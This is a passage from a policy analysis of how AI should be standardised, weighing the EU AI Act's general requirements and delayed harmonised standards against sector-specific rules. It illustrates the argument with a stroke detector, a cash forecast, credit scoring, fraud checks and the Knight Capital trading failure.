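The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the American counterpart, is voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out the context and who could be harmed), measure the risks, and manage them. NIST expressly leaves the level of tolerable risk to organisations, regulators and the law.

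### The unfinished European standards

The EU planned to define the Act's adjectives more precisely through harmonised standards, which are technical documents that the Commission requests from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Authorities presume that a provider who follows one complies with the matching part of the Act, so companies badly want them.

The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to EPRS's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lawmakers acknowledged that late standards had contributed to a heavier compliance burden than they expected. They postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

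By October 2026 only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, was in force. CEN-CENELEC announced it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system, the subject of Article 17. None of the seven articles in the table has its own harmonised standard yet.

The others are still drafts. CEN and CENELEC sent the one on risk management to their members for comment in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the planned publication date for the cybersecurity standard, and its *prEN 18229-1* gives May 2027 for the logging standard. EAIF estimates that companies need at least 12 months to implement such standards. By that estimate, a lender's supplier would have too little time to implement either one before December 2027, even if both appear on schedule. The Commission must also review each standard before it carries legal weight.

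To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 to skip the final vote on a draft if members supported it at the comment stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. Members' comments on such a draft will have to wait for the next version, so a standard may go into force with a mistake that someone has already spotted. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman asked the Commission in November 2026 for more openness about how these standards are made.

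This weakens the claim that a general law gives companies certainty. It doesn't refute the case for a general standard, though, because twelve sets of sector standards might well have taken longer.

### Chatbots that belong to no sector

General-purpose chatbots are the hardest AI systems to regulate by sector. People ask them about chest pain and pensions, but the companies behind them don't sell them as medical devices or financial advisers. Whether EU medical device law covers a product depends on its "intended purpose", the use the manufacturer states in its instructions and sales material. A company that markets a general assistant and tells users to see a doctor therefore usually stays outside that law, even if many people ask the assistant about their symptoms.

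In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people do ask. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten, and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, with options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use any source.

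| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either question, partly because they left out important details and didn't always pick out the right suggestion from the chatbot's answers. The models date from 2024 and the patients were imaginary, so the results may not apply to current chatbots or real emergencies. But the study does show that a model's own score can be a poor guide to how well people do with it, and a medical exam for chatbots would have missed the problem.

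Chatbots can get questions about money wrong in a similar way. In 2025 the British consumer group Which? asked chatbots how to invest a yearly tax-free savings allowance of £25,000. ChatGPT and Copilot did not point out that the limit is £20,000.

A general rule could require a chatbot's developer to test how ordinary people use it, whatever they ask about. A medical regulator could instead claim authority over any product that people use for health questions, but it would then be regulating search engines too, and a financial regulator could claim the same chatbot because people also ask it about money.

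The AI Act only partly does this. It also uses intended purpose to decide what is high-risk, so a general chatbot doesn't have to meet Articles 9 to 15 just because people use it as a doctor. The Act sets separate duties for the underlying models, but according to EPRS, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these duties by October 2026. It points companies to a code of practice, which doesn't give them the presumption of compliance that harmonised standards would. For now, some of the people harmed go to court, and Trout and colleagues report wrongful-death suits over AI in 2025 and 2026.

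### How good is good enough?

Critics of general standards object that a standard covering every use of AI can't set one acceptable level of performance. A 5% error rate might be excellent for a cash forecast and terrible for a stroke detector that works without a radiologist.

Supporters answer that the Act scales its duties by risk. The European Commission describes four levels, from banned practices down to minimal risk, and says that most AI poses limited or no risk. The loan model and the stroke detector therefore carry heavy duties, while the cash forecast carries almost none. This matches the stakes better than a single rule for all of finance would. The boundaries between levels do need some adjustment. In 2026 lawmakers narrowed the definition of "safety component" because, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the old one risked making too many systems high-risk.

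Within the high-risk level, the Act lets providers set the limits but requires them to justify their choices. Article 8, reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires them to take account of the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. McCormack and Bendechache write that providers must document their metrics and thresholds and explain why those metrics suit the system. For example, the maker of a stroke detector might declare that it misses at most 5% of strokes when a radiologist reads every scan, and explain why that is safe enough.

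A written justification is a reasonable answer, and arguably better than a number set by the EU. Clinicians disagree by a factor of eight about the right threshold for ovarian surgery, so a central committee has no obviously correct figure to choose. A written justification at least lets other people challenge the reasoning.

However, it also gives the provider a lot of freedom. A company could find respectable support for almost any threshold in the clinicians' range, and a lender's supplier could leave out the harm to applicants whom the lender wrongly refuses. Agreed measures would limit that freedom, but McCormack and Bendechache reviewed 63 publications and found well-developed measures mainly for fairness. The draft cybersecurity standard aims to supply objective criteria for judging whether a safeguard is adequate, and Article 15 needs similar criteria for accuracy.

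The system therefore depends on a reviewer who can tell a good justification from a bad one. A stroke detector needs a reviewer who knows stroke care. For a loan model, the Act lets the provider do its own conformity assessment (the check before sale that an AI system meets the legal requirements), so the company that chose the limit may be the only one to judge it before launch.

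## The case for standards written sector by sector

If only someone who knows stroke care can judge the limits for a stroke detector, it seems odd to let anyone else write the standard. Many medical device makers and sector regulators, and some researchers who study standards, therefore want each sector to write its own requirements for AI. The device makers have a commercial interest, since they would rather comply with one law than two. The researchers have a more basic objection, that nobody can test a system against a general standard until somebody adds the details of a particular field.

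### Three blanks in the word "robust"

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) make this argument about robustness, which the AI Act requires at an "appropriate" level. They start from the usual intuition that a model is robust when small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. A tester can't do much with this definition because it doesn't specify which changes to make, which output should stay stable, or how much it may change.

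Tamponi and colleagues therefore separate the "robustness of what" (the measure of performance that should hold steady) from the "robustness to what" (the disturbances the system should withstand). A tester also needs a limit. With all three in place, the requirement becomes something a system can pass or fail:

performance on normal inputs − performance on disturbed inputs ≤ limit.

The right measure depends on which errors matter. A filter that selects videos for children should almost never let a harmful one through, even if it blocks many harmless ones. A shop may want a shoplifting detector that catches most thieves, even if it also raises false alarms. The disturbances that systems face also vary. Makers of self-driving cars have to worry about people who deliberately alter the inputs, while an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus may not. The limit should be tighter where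 the stakes are higher.

A general standard can leave the three blanks empty or fill them in the same way for everyone. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote, the EU had adopted only one international document on robustness, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which gives an overview of test methods for neural networks. It describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no system can do.

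The European Commission has given differing guidance on whether standards should be sector-specific. It formally asked the standards bodies to include specifications for particular domains where relevant. But its research centre wants a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. It still expects the general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses, which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible.

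The argument is conceptual, as it includes no evidence that companies following general standards build less robust systems. It is still a good argument, because no system can fail a requirement that isn't fully specified.

### Filling in the blanks

Tamponi and colleagues take their detailed examples from medicine, but the same method works for a cash forecast.

| | Stroke detector | Cash forecast |
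|---|---|---|
| What should hold steady | The share of strokes it flags | The size of the weekly error, in pounds |
| What might disturb it | A new make of scanner, rarer groups of patients, noisier images | A sudden rise in interest rates, customers who start paying late |
| How to test it | Use scans from other hospitals, score each group separately, add noise to old scans | Replay past shocks, or delay the payments in old records |
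| What determines the limit | The harm from extra missed strokes | The cash and credit the company has in reserve |

Suppose a stroke detector is tested on 1,000 scans, 100 of which show strokes. It flags 95 of the strokes and raises 90 false alarms, so its accuracy is 90.5%. On a matching set of scans from a new make of scanner, it flags only 90 strokes and raises the same number of false alarms. It now misses twice as many strokes, but its accuracy has fallen only to 90%. A provider that chose accuracy as its measure and allowed it to fall by up to one percentage point could truthfully report that the detector was robust. The detector would fail a stroke standard that allowed the share of strokes flagged to fall by at most two points.

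Detectors are harder to test on rarer groups of patients. If 2% of strokes occur in people who have had brain surgery, and the detector flags 60% of those strokes and 95% of the rest, it still flags over 94% overall. A standard would therefore have to require a separate result for that group. By the 3/*n* rule, testing for a 5% limit on misses in that group takes about 60 strokes from it, so hospitals would have to collect about 3,000 strokes in all. Nobody can collect enough cases for every conceivable group, so somebody who knows stroke care has to choose which groups to test.

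Image noise is relatively easy to test. A lower dose of radiation gives a noisier scan, and a tester can simulate this by adding noise to existing scans on a computer. But the tester still needs to know what doses hospitals use.

Suppose a company's weekly cash forecast is normally wrong by about £50,000. If a customer who owes £400,000 pays a month late, the forecast for the week the payment was due is out by £400,000. This could be a disaster for a company with a £300,000 overdraft and nothing in the bank, but a company with £2 million in the bank may hardly notice. A treasurer can also test a model built on years of low interest rates against data from 2022, when central banks raised rates quickly, to see how well it would have performed.

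Hospitals can find out which scanners are on the market, but the treasurer can't list every disturbance in advance, because the next economic shock may not resemble any earlier one. The treasurer will see the errors within weeks, so a cash reserve may protect better than more testing.

Someone who knows the field can easily fill in either set of blanks. However, the company's limit comes from its own bank balance, which no financial standard could specify, and a loan model would need different entries.

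Medicine has the same problem. Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of disease detectors that used the same general type of neural network. The first detector looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its testers tried it on six kinds of deliberately altered image, each at three strengths. The second looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its testers trained it on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and checked whether it still worked on American ones. Both teams measured the change in how well the detector ranked sick patients above healthy ones, but the tests otherwise had little in common.

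Some of this difference may just reflect what each team wanted to study. A fraudster could also alter a chest X-ray, and a kidney cancer detector could also be used on unfamiliar kinds of patients. But if the two detectors do need different tests, a single standard for medical AI would leave nearly the same details unspecified as a general one. The robustness argument shows that someone has to specify those details for each use. It supports giving that job to a sector only because the people who know the use tend to work there.

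### What sectors already have

Medicine has widely accepted ethical principles: respect patients' choices, do good, avoid harm and be just. Tamponi and colleagues argue that sector standards can turn such principles into measurable criteria. For example, a general restriction on using patient data may need an exception in healthcare so that developers can use records with patients' identities removed.

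A sector can also decide what deserves most attention. In *FUTURE-AI*, 117 experts from 50 countries spent two years agreeing on 30 recommendations for medical AI under six principles. One is universality, roughly whether a tool works outside the place where it was developed. General lists tend to treat this as part of robustness, but singling it out makes sense in medicine because hospitals differ so much in their equipment and patients.

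Finance has no code of ethics as familiar as medicine's. Lenders have legal duties to their customers, but a treasurer and a loan officer don't share a set of priorities the way a radiologist and a surgeon do, so this argument for sector standards is weaker in finance.

Professional liability gives people a reason to use AI carefully. A radiologist who ignores an obvious stroke because the software missed it may face a lawsuit or lose the right to practise. But liability may fall on the wrong party. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by British MPs and peers, says that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. If the software maker's contract leaves the hospital responsible for all errors, the maker has less reason to fix them.

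Established sectors may also have channels for reporting accidents. Medical device makers must report serious incidents to regulators, who then have some chance of noticing that the same update has caused problems in several hospitals. By contrast, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting for the most advanced general-purpose AI among ten critical gaps in the UK's safety framework.

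Finally, sector regulators have inspectors who know the work. Katherine Holden of techUK, a trade association for technology companies, told the UK Parliament that regulators are well placed to find gaps because they understand the existing rules in their field and how people there use the technology. An inspector who has visited many radiology departments will know whether "a radiologist reads every scan" is true at night, while someone who has only audited AI companies probably won't.

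### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

The UK, which has no general AI law, has tried to build a policy on this expertise. A minister's written answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that existing regulators oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". This approach seems about right for three different systems: the medicines regulator deals with a stroke detector, the financial regulator deals with a consumer loan model, and no regulator checks a company's private cash forecast.

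The approach is not purely sectoral. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) names Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office as examples of the regulators involved. Ofcom covers communications, but the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law across the whole economy. A lender that mishandles applicants' data may therefore have to answer to it as well as to the financial regulator.

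Parliament's support for the approach has weakened. In 2024 the Commons science committee thought the approach was right but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators lacked powers, according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*. *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, took the committee's report as a sign that the approach was "unravelling", although the main regulators had told the committee they were "well-placed" to handle AI. By September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights was calling the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and asking for an AI Bill and a new regulator.

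Ministers have not ruled out further AI regulation. A government spokesperson said in September that nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote in a letter that month that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But he had no plans to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, 2026).

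In October the British government proposed a power that doesn't fit the sector model at all. It added a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

In early December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, nevertheless defended reliance on sector rules. He rejected mandatory independent checks before release as "counter-productive" and said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). His main concern was that Britain depends on American AI and could lose access to it. That may be a reason to be cautious about any strict rule, but it doesn't favour sector rules over general ones, because a demanding medical standard could also keep an American product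 out of British hospitals.

### When regulators get too close to an industry

A regulator that deals with the same companies for years may come to share their views. Its staff rely on the industry for data and expertise, and some may hope to work there later. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to obtain regulation that serves their own interests, a problem now known as regulatory capture.

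Sector standards give companies an opportunity to favour their own products, because whoever sets the details decides which products pass. If one large scanner manufacturer dominated the committee on stroke software, the list of disturbances to test for might cover only its own scanners. Hospitals that had bought a rival's machines would then not know how well the software worked on them.

Supporters can reply that a general AI regulator would face lobbying too, mostly from the few companies that supply the most advanced models. A medical regulator at least hears from doctors, hospitals and patients as well as manufacturers. Publishing the list of disturbances would also help, since a rival manufacturer could point out that its scanners were missing. Tamponi and colleagues propose that general standards set minimum requirements for evidence, which would stop a committee friendly to manufacturers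 from dropping a test altogether.

The government can also put pressure on regulators. A witness told the UK Parliament in October 2025 that ministers had asked regulators to explain how they would support the government's aims, and that regulators had significant gaps in capability and resources. Regulators told MPs and peers in February 2026 that they needed more money and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). A regulator that can't afford its own AI experts has to rely on the industry's, which makes capture more likely. This suggests that a sector approach works only as well as its funding allows, though it doesn't show that sector regulators are easier to capture than a general one would be.

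### Fast sectors, slow sectors and conflicting definitions

Some sectors will finish their standards years before others. Even medicine, which has strong regulators and many researchers, is not ready. St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, write that the field has "not sufficiently defined" trustworthy AI for manufacturers to be confident of meeting European safety and performance requirements. They propose a framework to fix this, as do Moreno-Sánchez, Del Ser and colleagues (2026) in *A design framework for operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in healthcare*, and *FUTURE-AI* provides a third. Manufacturers now have several frameworks to choose from but still no standard.

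Uneven progress is partly a strength, because a sector that is ready doesn't have to wait for the rest. The general European standards are late as well. To keep sector standards up to date, Tamponi and colleagues propose a shared collection of recommended tests. Standards bodies would maintain it, and companies could suggest additions. If tuberculosis researchers found a better way to test a model on unfamiliar patients, stroke researchers could use it too. But a committee would still have to decide which tests a company must pass, and that takes time.

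Companies that work in several sectors worry about having to test the same product more than once. A supplier might sell the same language model to a hospital and a bank, and find that "robust" means coping with misspelt symptoms at the hospital and resisting fraudsters at the bank. It would then have to run two sets of tests. That cost is hard to avoid if the risks really differ, and a general standard would only hide it. But two different definitions of the same test, or two formats for the same report, would waste money.

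Tamponi and colleagues answer that sector standards "do not entail fragmentation" if they build on general ones. The general standards would set the terms and principles, and each sector would add its own disturbances, measures and limits. This would prevent much of the waste, provided that sectors use the shared terms. The best-known recent argument for sector standards on robustness therefore also calls for general standards.

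Regulators can also coordinate without a general law. In November 2026 the UK's four main digital regulators wrote jointly to companies launching personal AI agents and told them to talk to regulators "early and openly". In the letter, quoted in *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026), they also complained that some companies' contact had not been consistent "across the relevant regulators". A company can evidently cooperate with one regulator while neglecting another. The Joint Committee on Human Rights counts the lack of a single coordinating body among the main faults of the British system.

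### Uses that have no regulator

The hardest objection to answer is that some uses of AI don't belong to any regulated sector. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told the UK Parliament in October 2025 that the UK regulates AI "only incidentally and not well". Nobody has a specific brief to regulate recruitment, employment or large parts of the public sector, such as benefits and tax. A faulty model that rejects a job applicant may do as much harm as one that refuses someone a loan, but only the lender has a regulator that knows its business.

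Birtwistle also said that rules on developing and selling AI exist only in safety domains, "like medicine". Medicine and finance both had powerful regulators long before they had much AI, so they make the sector approach look better than it would elsewhere.

General-purpose models fall into the same gap. The lawyer John Buyers told Breese that British laws on medical devices and financial services may apply to some AI, but that there is "nothing framed specifically at frontier models" (the most capable ones). In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare the United States' reliance on laws written for other industries to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, because each new patch makes the next one harder to add. They want Congress to create an expert agency instead.

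Supporters of sector standards could ask for a new regulator for each neglected field, starting with recruitment. This would work for hiring, because it is a recognisable activity with its own professionals, but not for a chatbot used for many different purposes. The other option is a general law that applies wherever no sector standard exists. It would protect the rejected job applicant sooner, but its requirements would leave the same details unspecified as Article 15 does until someone who understands recruitment supplied them.

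## The case for common methods with limits set for each use

A rejected job applicant would benefit from a general law that already applies and from limits set by someone who understands recruitment. Regulators can provide both if they divide the work. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) propose that general standards define the test methods and the form of the evidence. A shorter document for each class of use, called a profile, would then set the measures, operating conditions and limits.

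Their main argument is that AI is usually one component of a larger system. A program that predicts when a machine will break down can't prevent accidents by itself. Its effect depends on how engineers read its predictions, whether false alarms have led them to ignore it, and how the factory schedules repairs. A standard for all AI can require the factory to study these things, but it can't set "performance thresholds that are meaningful across all sectors".

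Bisconti and Galisai connect the layers with "hooks", places in the general standard where a profile inserts its own figures. A general standard on robustness might describe how to test a model on unfamiliar data and how to check its probabilities. A profile for hospital triage could cite those tests and add the minimum share of sick patients the model must identify. A rail profile could cite the same tests with different figures, and a laboratory could use the same tools for both.

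Some problems are the same everywhere, and the general layer can solve them once. For example, many AI models give slightly different outputs when run twice on the same input, so a tester can't demand identical results. Bisconti and Galisai propose checking instead whether the measured property, such as the share of strokes missed, stays stable. The tester fixes the random seed and the software versions for a baseline, then varies the conditions and reports how much the result changes.

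The proposal is a white paper and includes no trial. It is vague about how narrow a profile should be. Its examples range from clinical decision support, which is a class of uses, to banking, which is a sector. A single profile for banking would set the same limits for the loan model and the cash forecast, so it would in effect be a sector standard.

### Two sample profiles

The table shows what narrow profiles might contain. The figures are invented.

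| Item in the general standard | Stroke detection profile | Cash forecasting profile |
|---|---|---|
| Use and conditions | Flags suspected strokes on adults' brain scans, where a radiologist reads every scan within an hour | Predicts weekly cash flows for a treasurer, who decides what to do |
| Measure of error | Share of strokes missed, and share of other scans flagged | Average weekly error in pounds, and number of weeks when cash runs short |
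| Limit | At most 5% missed and 12% wrongly flagged, with 95% confidence | A smaller average error than the old method's |
| Test data | Scans from hospitals that supplied no training data | Two years of past records, then three months beside the old method |
| Accuracy of probabilities | Where the software gives a 2% chance of stroke, about 2 scans in 100 show one | Cash flow falls within the forecast's 90% range in about nine weeks out of ten |
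| Results by group | Age, sex, earlier brain surgery and make of scanner | None |
| Log | Scan, probability, software version and radiologist's finding | Forecast, result and software version |
| Events that require a new test | A retrained model, a new make of scanner, or slower reading by radiologists | A retrained model, a month of unusually large errors, or a link to automatic payments |
| Who checks the evidence | An independent assessor working with a stroke specialist | The company's finance director |

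The conditions in the top row matter as much as the limits. A hospital with no radiologist at night would fall outside this profile and need a separate profile with a stricter limit.

The words "with 95% confidence" also make the limit stricter than it looks. A detector that misses 5 of 100 strokes has an observed miss rate of 5%, but its true rate could be as high as about 10%, so it fails. A detector that misses 10 of 340 would just pass. If the first detector also flags 90 of 900 normal scans, its true false alarm rate is probably below 12%, so it meets the limit on false alarms.

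The profile should also specify how common strokes are among the scans, as Bisconti and Galisai suggest for triage. Suppose a detector flags 95% of scans that show a stroke and 10% of those that don't. If one scan in ten shows a stroke, about half of the detector's alarms are correct. If one in fifty does, only about a sixth are, and a radiologist who finds that five alarms in six are false may start to ignore them.

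The cash forecasting profile requires much weaker proof because borrowing £50,000 for a week to cover a shortfall costs about £96 at 10% a year. Three months gives 13 weekly forecasts, and even if cash never runs short, that rules out only shortfall rates above about 20%. Showing that shortfalls happen in fewer than 1% of weeks would take nearly six years without one, which is longer than a treasurer could reasonably wait.

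Both profiles use the same check on probabilities, which compares the model's predictions with what happened. The stroke profile also needs this check for each group of patients, because a detector can be right on average while underestimating the risk for older people. The cash forecasting profile can leave the row for groups empty, which is still useful because it shows that somebody considered the question.

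The logs need to record the data that the measures require. If a hospital doesn't record the radiologist's finding next to the software's probability, nobody can later work out how many strokes the software missed.

The last row of the table addresses a problem with having two layers. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a medical regulator and a digital regulator may each assume the other is responsible for a particular check. They recommend cross-training and cooperation, but naming the responsible body in the profile would take fewer resources.

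### One framework tried on two systems

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea by applying one assurance framework to two very different systems. One tagged business documents at a large private company, and the other helped a public agency decide who should get housing assistance.

The framework tells an outside assessor whom to interview, from the managers who wanted the system to the people it affects, and what to ask them. The assessor then grades each stage of the project, from the idea to monitoring after launch, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Each stage gets separate grades for how the team worked and for the results.

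Kim and colleagues interviewed four people about the document tool and seven about the housing tool. They found problems in both tools by asking the same questions. The company had built the document tool partly because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI, and a designer said the team was "building something that no one was asking for". One user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected the people seeking help, but had no way to find out.

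Other parts of the framework transferred less well. Some staff without technical backgrounds struggled with the questions, and one doubted people who needed housing would understand them at all. Kim and colleagues also interviewed six experts on assurance and governance, three of whom had worked at large financial companies. One expert repeatedly said the framework was too high-level. Terms such as "harm" and "data" can also mean different things in finance and healthcare. Three experts thought companies would be more willing to take part if the process were tailored to each domain. This matters because one of these experts couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance.

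This is modest support for common methods. The researchers tested their own framework and revised the questions after trying it on the first system. They didn't collect the systems' data or performance figures, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the grading of results. Neither system was medical or financial.

The pilot also didn't test limits that depend on the use. The framework gives every category equal weight and is meant to suit any use, so a document tool and a housing tool could get the same grade, even though a mistake by the housing tool might leave a family homeless. A profile would have to account for that difference in possible harm.

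### Different stakes under one roof

The argument for profiles based on use rather than sector is that stakes vary a great deal within a bank or a hospital.

| Use | A typical serious error | Who mainly bears it | When someone notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash forecasting | The company keeps too little in the bank | The company | Within weeks |
| Credit scoring | The lender refuses someone who would have repaid | The applicant | Often never |
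| Fraud detection | The bank blocks an honest customer's card | The customer | When the card fails |
| Automated trading | A program sends thousands of wrong orders | The firm, and sometimes other traders | Within minutes, but the loss grows as quickly |
| Diagnosis | The hospital misses a stroke | The patient | Within hours, or never |
| Appointment scheduling | A patient gets a late appointment | The patient | Within days |
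| Billing | The hospital charges for the wrong treatment | The patient or insurer | When the bill arrives |

A wrong hospital bill is more like a wrongly blocked bank card than a missed stroke. It is annoying and can be expensive, but the patient usually finds out and can get the money back. A wrong credit score is more like a wrong diagnosis, because the person it harms may never find out. For a trading program, a quick way to stop it matters far more than an explanation of each order.

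Even these categories are fairly broad. Scheduling software that picks a bad slot for a routine eye test does little harm, but if the same software is used to decide which patients with chest pain to see first, it is doing triage, and a bad choice could kill someone.

The European Commission makes a similarly fine distinction in its examples for the AI Act. A public authority's system that invites people for screening, such as mammograms, is high-risk if it also evaluates their eligibility, but a system that only identifies people who need preventive care is not. This seems reasonable if people who get no invitation can still ask for the test, but if they rarely ask, the invitations effectively determine who gets screened.

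Kennedy-Mayo and Gord found that the EU expert group, the OECD and NIST all agree that the importance of each trustworthiness goal depends on context, and that some goals don't apply everywhere. But their general guidelines don't specify how much each goal should count for a particular use.

### Credit scores and fraud checks

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, taking finance use by use. Point 5(b), in the text published by Springlex (2024), covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, except systems that detect financial fraud. According to Recital 58, credit scores are high-risk because they affect access to money, housing, electricity and telephone services, and may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

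The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) draw the boundaries more precisely. They classify a model that scores a consumer for a mortgage as high-risk, but not one that scores companies from their accounts, even if an owner personally backs the loan. Point 5(b) covers software that assesses the borrower and sets the interest rate in one process, but not software that only sets the rate. The Commission also excludes loans for leisure and travel because it considers them non-essential. These guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation.

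The fraud exception applies only if the system's main purpose is to detect fraud. The Commission's typical example is a tool that spots forged identity documents or altered bank statements. Such a tool stays outside point 5(b) "even if its output may be used for the creditworthiness assessment".

There are good reasons to treat fraud checks differently from credit assessments. An honest applicant can often clear up a suspicion of fraud by showing the original document, but can't prove in advance that they will repay a loan. Telling applicants exactly how a fraud check works would also help fraudsters get past it.

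A fraud check can harm more honest people than its accuracy suggests. Suppose 100 of 10,000 loan applications are fraudulent, and a detector catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the honest ones. It flags 278 applications, and 198 of those, or 71%, are honest. If the lender phones the flagged applicants and asks for documents, most lose a day or two. If the lender refuses them automatically, they are no better off than people with bad credit scores, and the lender may also have recorded them as suspected fraudsters.

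The stakes therefore depend on what the lender does with the flag, but the exception for fraud detection applies largely regardless of this. A profile could require the lender to let people respond before refusing them. Data protection law still applies to fraud checks, but the AI Act's high-risk duties would not.

The Commission's draft treats insurance differently. Point 5(c) of Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance and has no fraud exception. An insurer's pricing system therefore remains high-risk even if it has a built-in fraud feature, although a separate fraud detection system would be outside the category. Annex III does not list car or home insurance.

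### A routine program that lost $460 million

A cash forecast is low-stakes as long as a treasurer reads it and decides what to do. If the company connects it to software that automatically borrows, invests or pays suppliers, a bad forecast can trigger many transactions before anyone looks at it. The 2012 failure at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, showed how quickly routine software can become dangerous.

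Knight's program, which passed customers' orders to the market, was ordinary software, not AI. According to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, a known coding defect prevented it from detecting when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. While processing 212 small orders, it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* from the SEC, the US securities regulator.

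According to SEC figures quoted by Courthouse News, this left Knight with about $3.5 billion of stocks it hadn't meant to buy and about $3.15 billion in bets against others. The firm lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. The loss averaged only about $115 per trade, so someone who judged the program by the cost of a single error would have called it low-stakes.

Knight had a chance to prevent this. The SEC found that an internal system sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* reports that the firm also lacked controls to block orders above preset credit or capital limits. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate and losses grew in proportion, a $100 million limit would have stopped the program in about 40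 seconds, and Knight would have lost around $7 million.

This kind of limit works just as well for AI, and nobody has to understand the model's reasoning to apply it. In a profile for automated trading, it should probably take priority over any requirement about average accuracy. A company that connects its cash forecast to automatic payments needs a similar limit on how much money the software can move in a day.

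### Errors that add up across companies

A cash forecast can also become more dangerous when many companies use the same one. Suppose 100 companies with the same bank each have a forecast that is typically wrong by £50,000 in a week. The bank has to provide the cash if they all need their overdrafts at once, so their total error matters to it.

If the errors are independent, some companies need more money than expected while others need less, and most of the errors cancel out. With *n* companies, a typical error of *s* and a correlation of *r* between any two companies' errors, the typical total error is

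*s* × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*).

If the errors are uncorrelated, the total error for 100 companies is typically £500,000. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about £1.65 million. If all the errors are identical, it is £5 million.

The effect gets worse as the number of companies grows. For 10,000 companies, the typical total error is £5 million if the errors are independent, but about £158 million if the correlation between them is 0.1. Each treasurer would still see an error of about £50,000 and have no reason to complain.

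A shared model is only one cause of correlation. A recession can make all the companies' forecasts wrong at once, whoever built them. A shared model can also be worth the risk if it is accurate enough. In the example with 100 companies, if a shared model's errors have a correlation of 0.1, its typical error would have to be about £15,000 to bring the total error back to £500,000.

Financial authorities worry about the same effect on a larger scale. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, warned in November 2024 that reliance on the same AI models and data could make markets move together more, and that reliance on a few suppliers could spread failures. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a shared weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice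 credit. It also considered that trading models might lead firms to take similar positions and sell at the same time. These warnings describe possible harms and do not show that shared AI models have already caused a crisis.

Correlated errors are a problem for the use-by-use approach because a profile normally covers one system in one setting. A cash forecast could meet its profile at every company and still cause trouble for the bank. Someone, most likely a financial supervisor, has to count how many firms rely on the same model. A profile could help by requiring each company to name the supplier of its model and setting stricter requirements once a model has many users.

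### Too many profiles

A practical objection is that many profiles would be needed. Annex III has eight broad areas, but the Commission's draft guidelines divide them into about 30 use cases, which don't cover uses outside the annex, such as medical devices and trading. The European standards bodies took more than three years to finish one harmonised standard, so 30 profiles might take a very long time.

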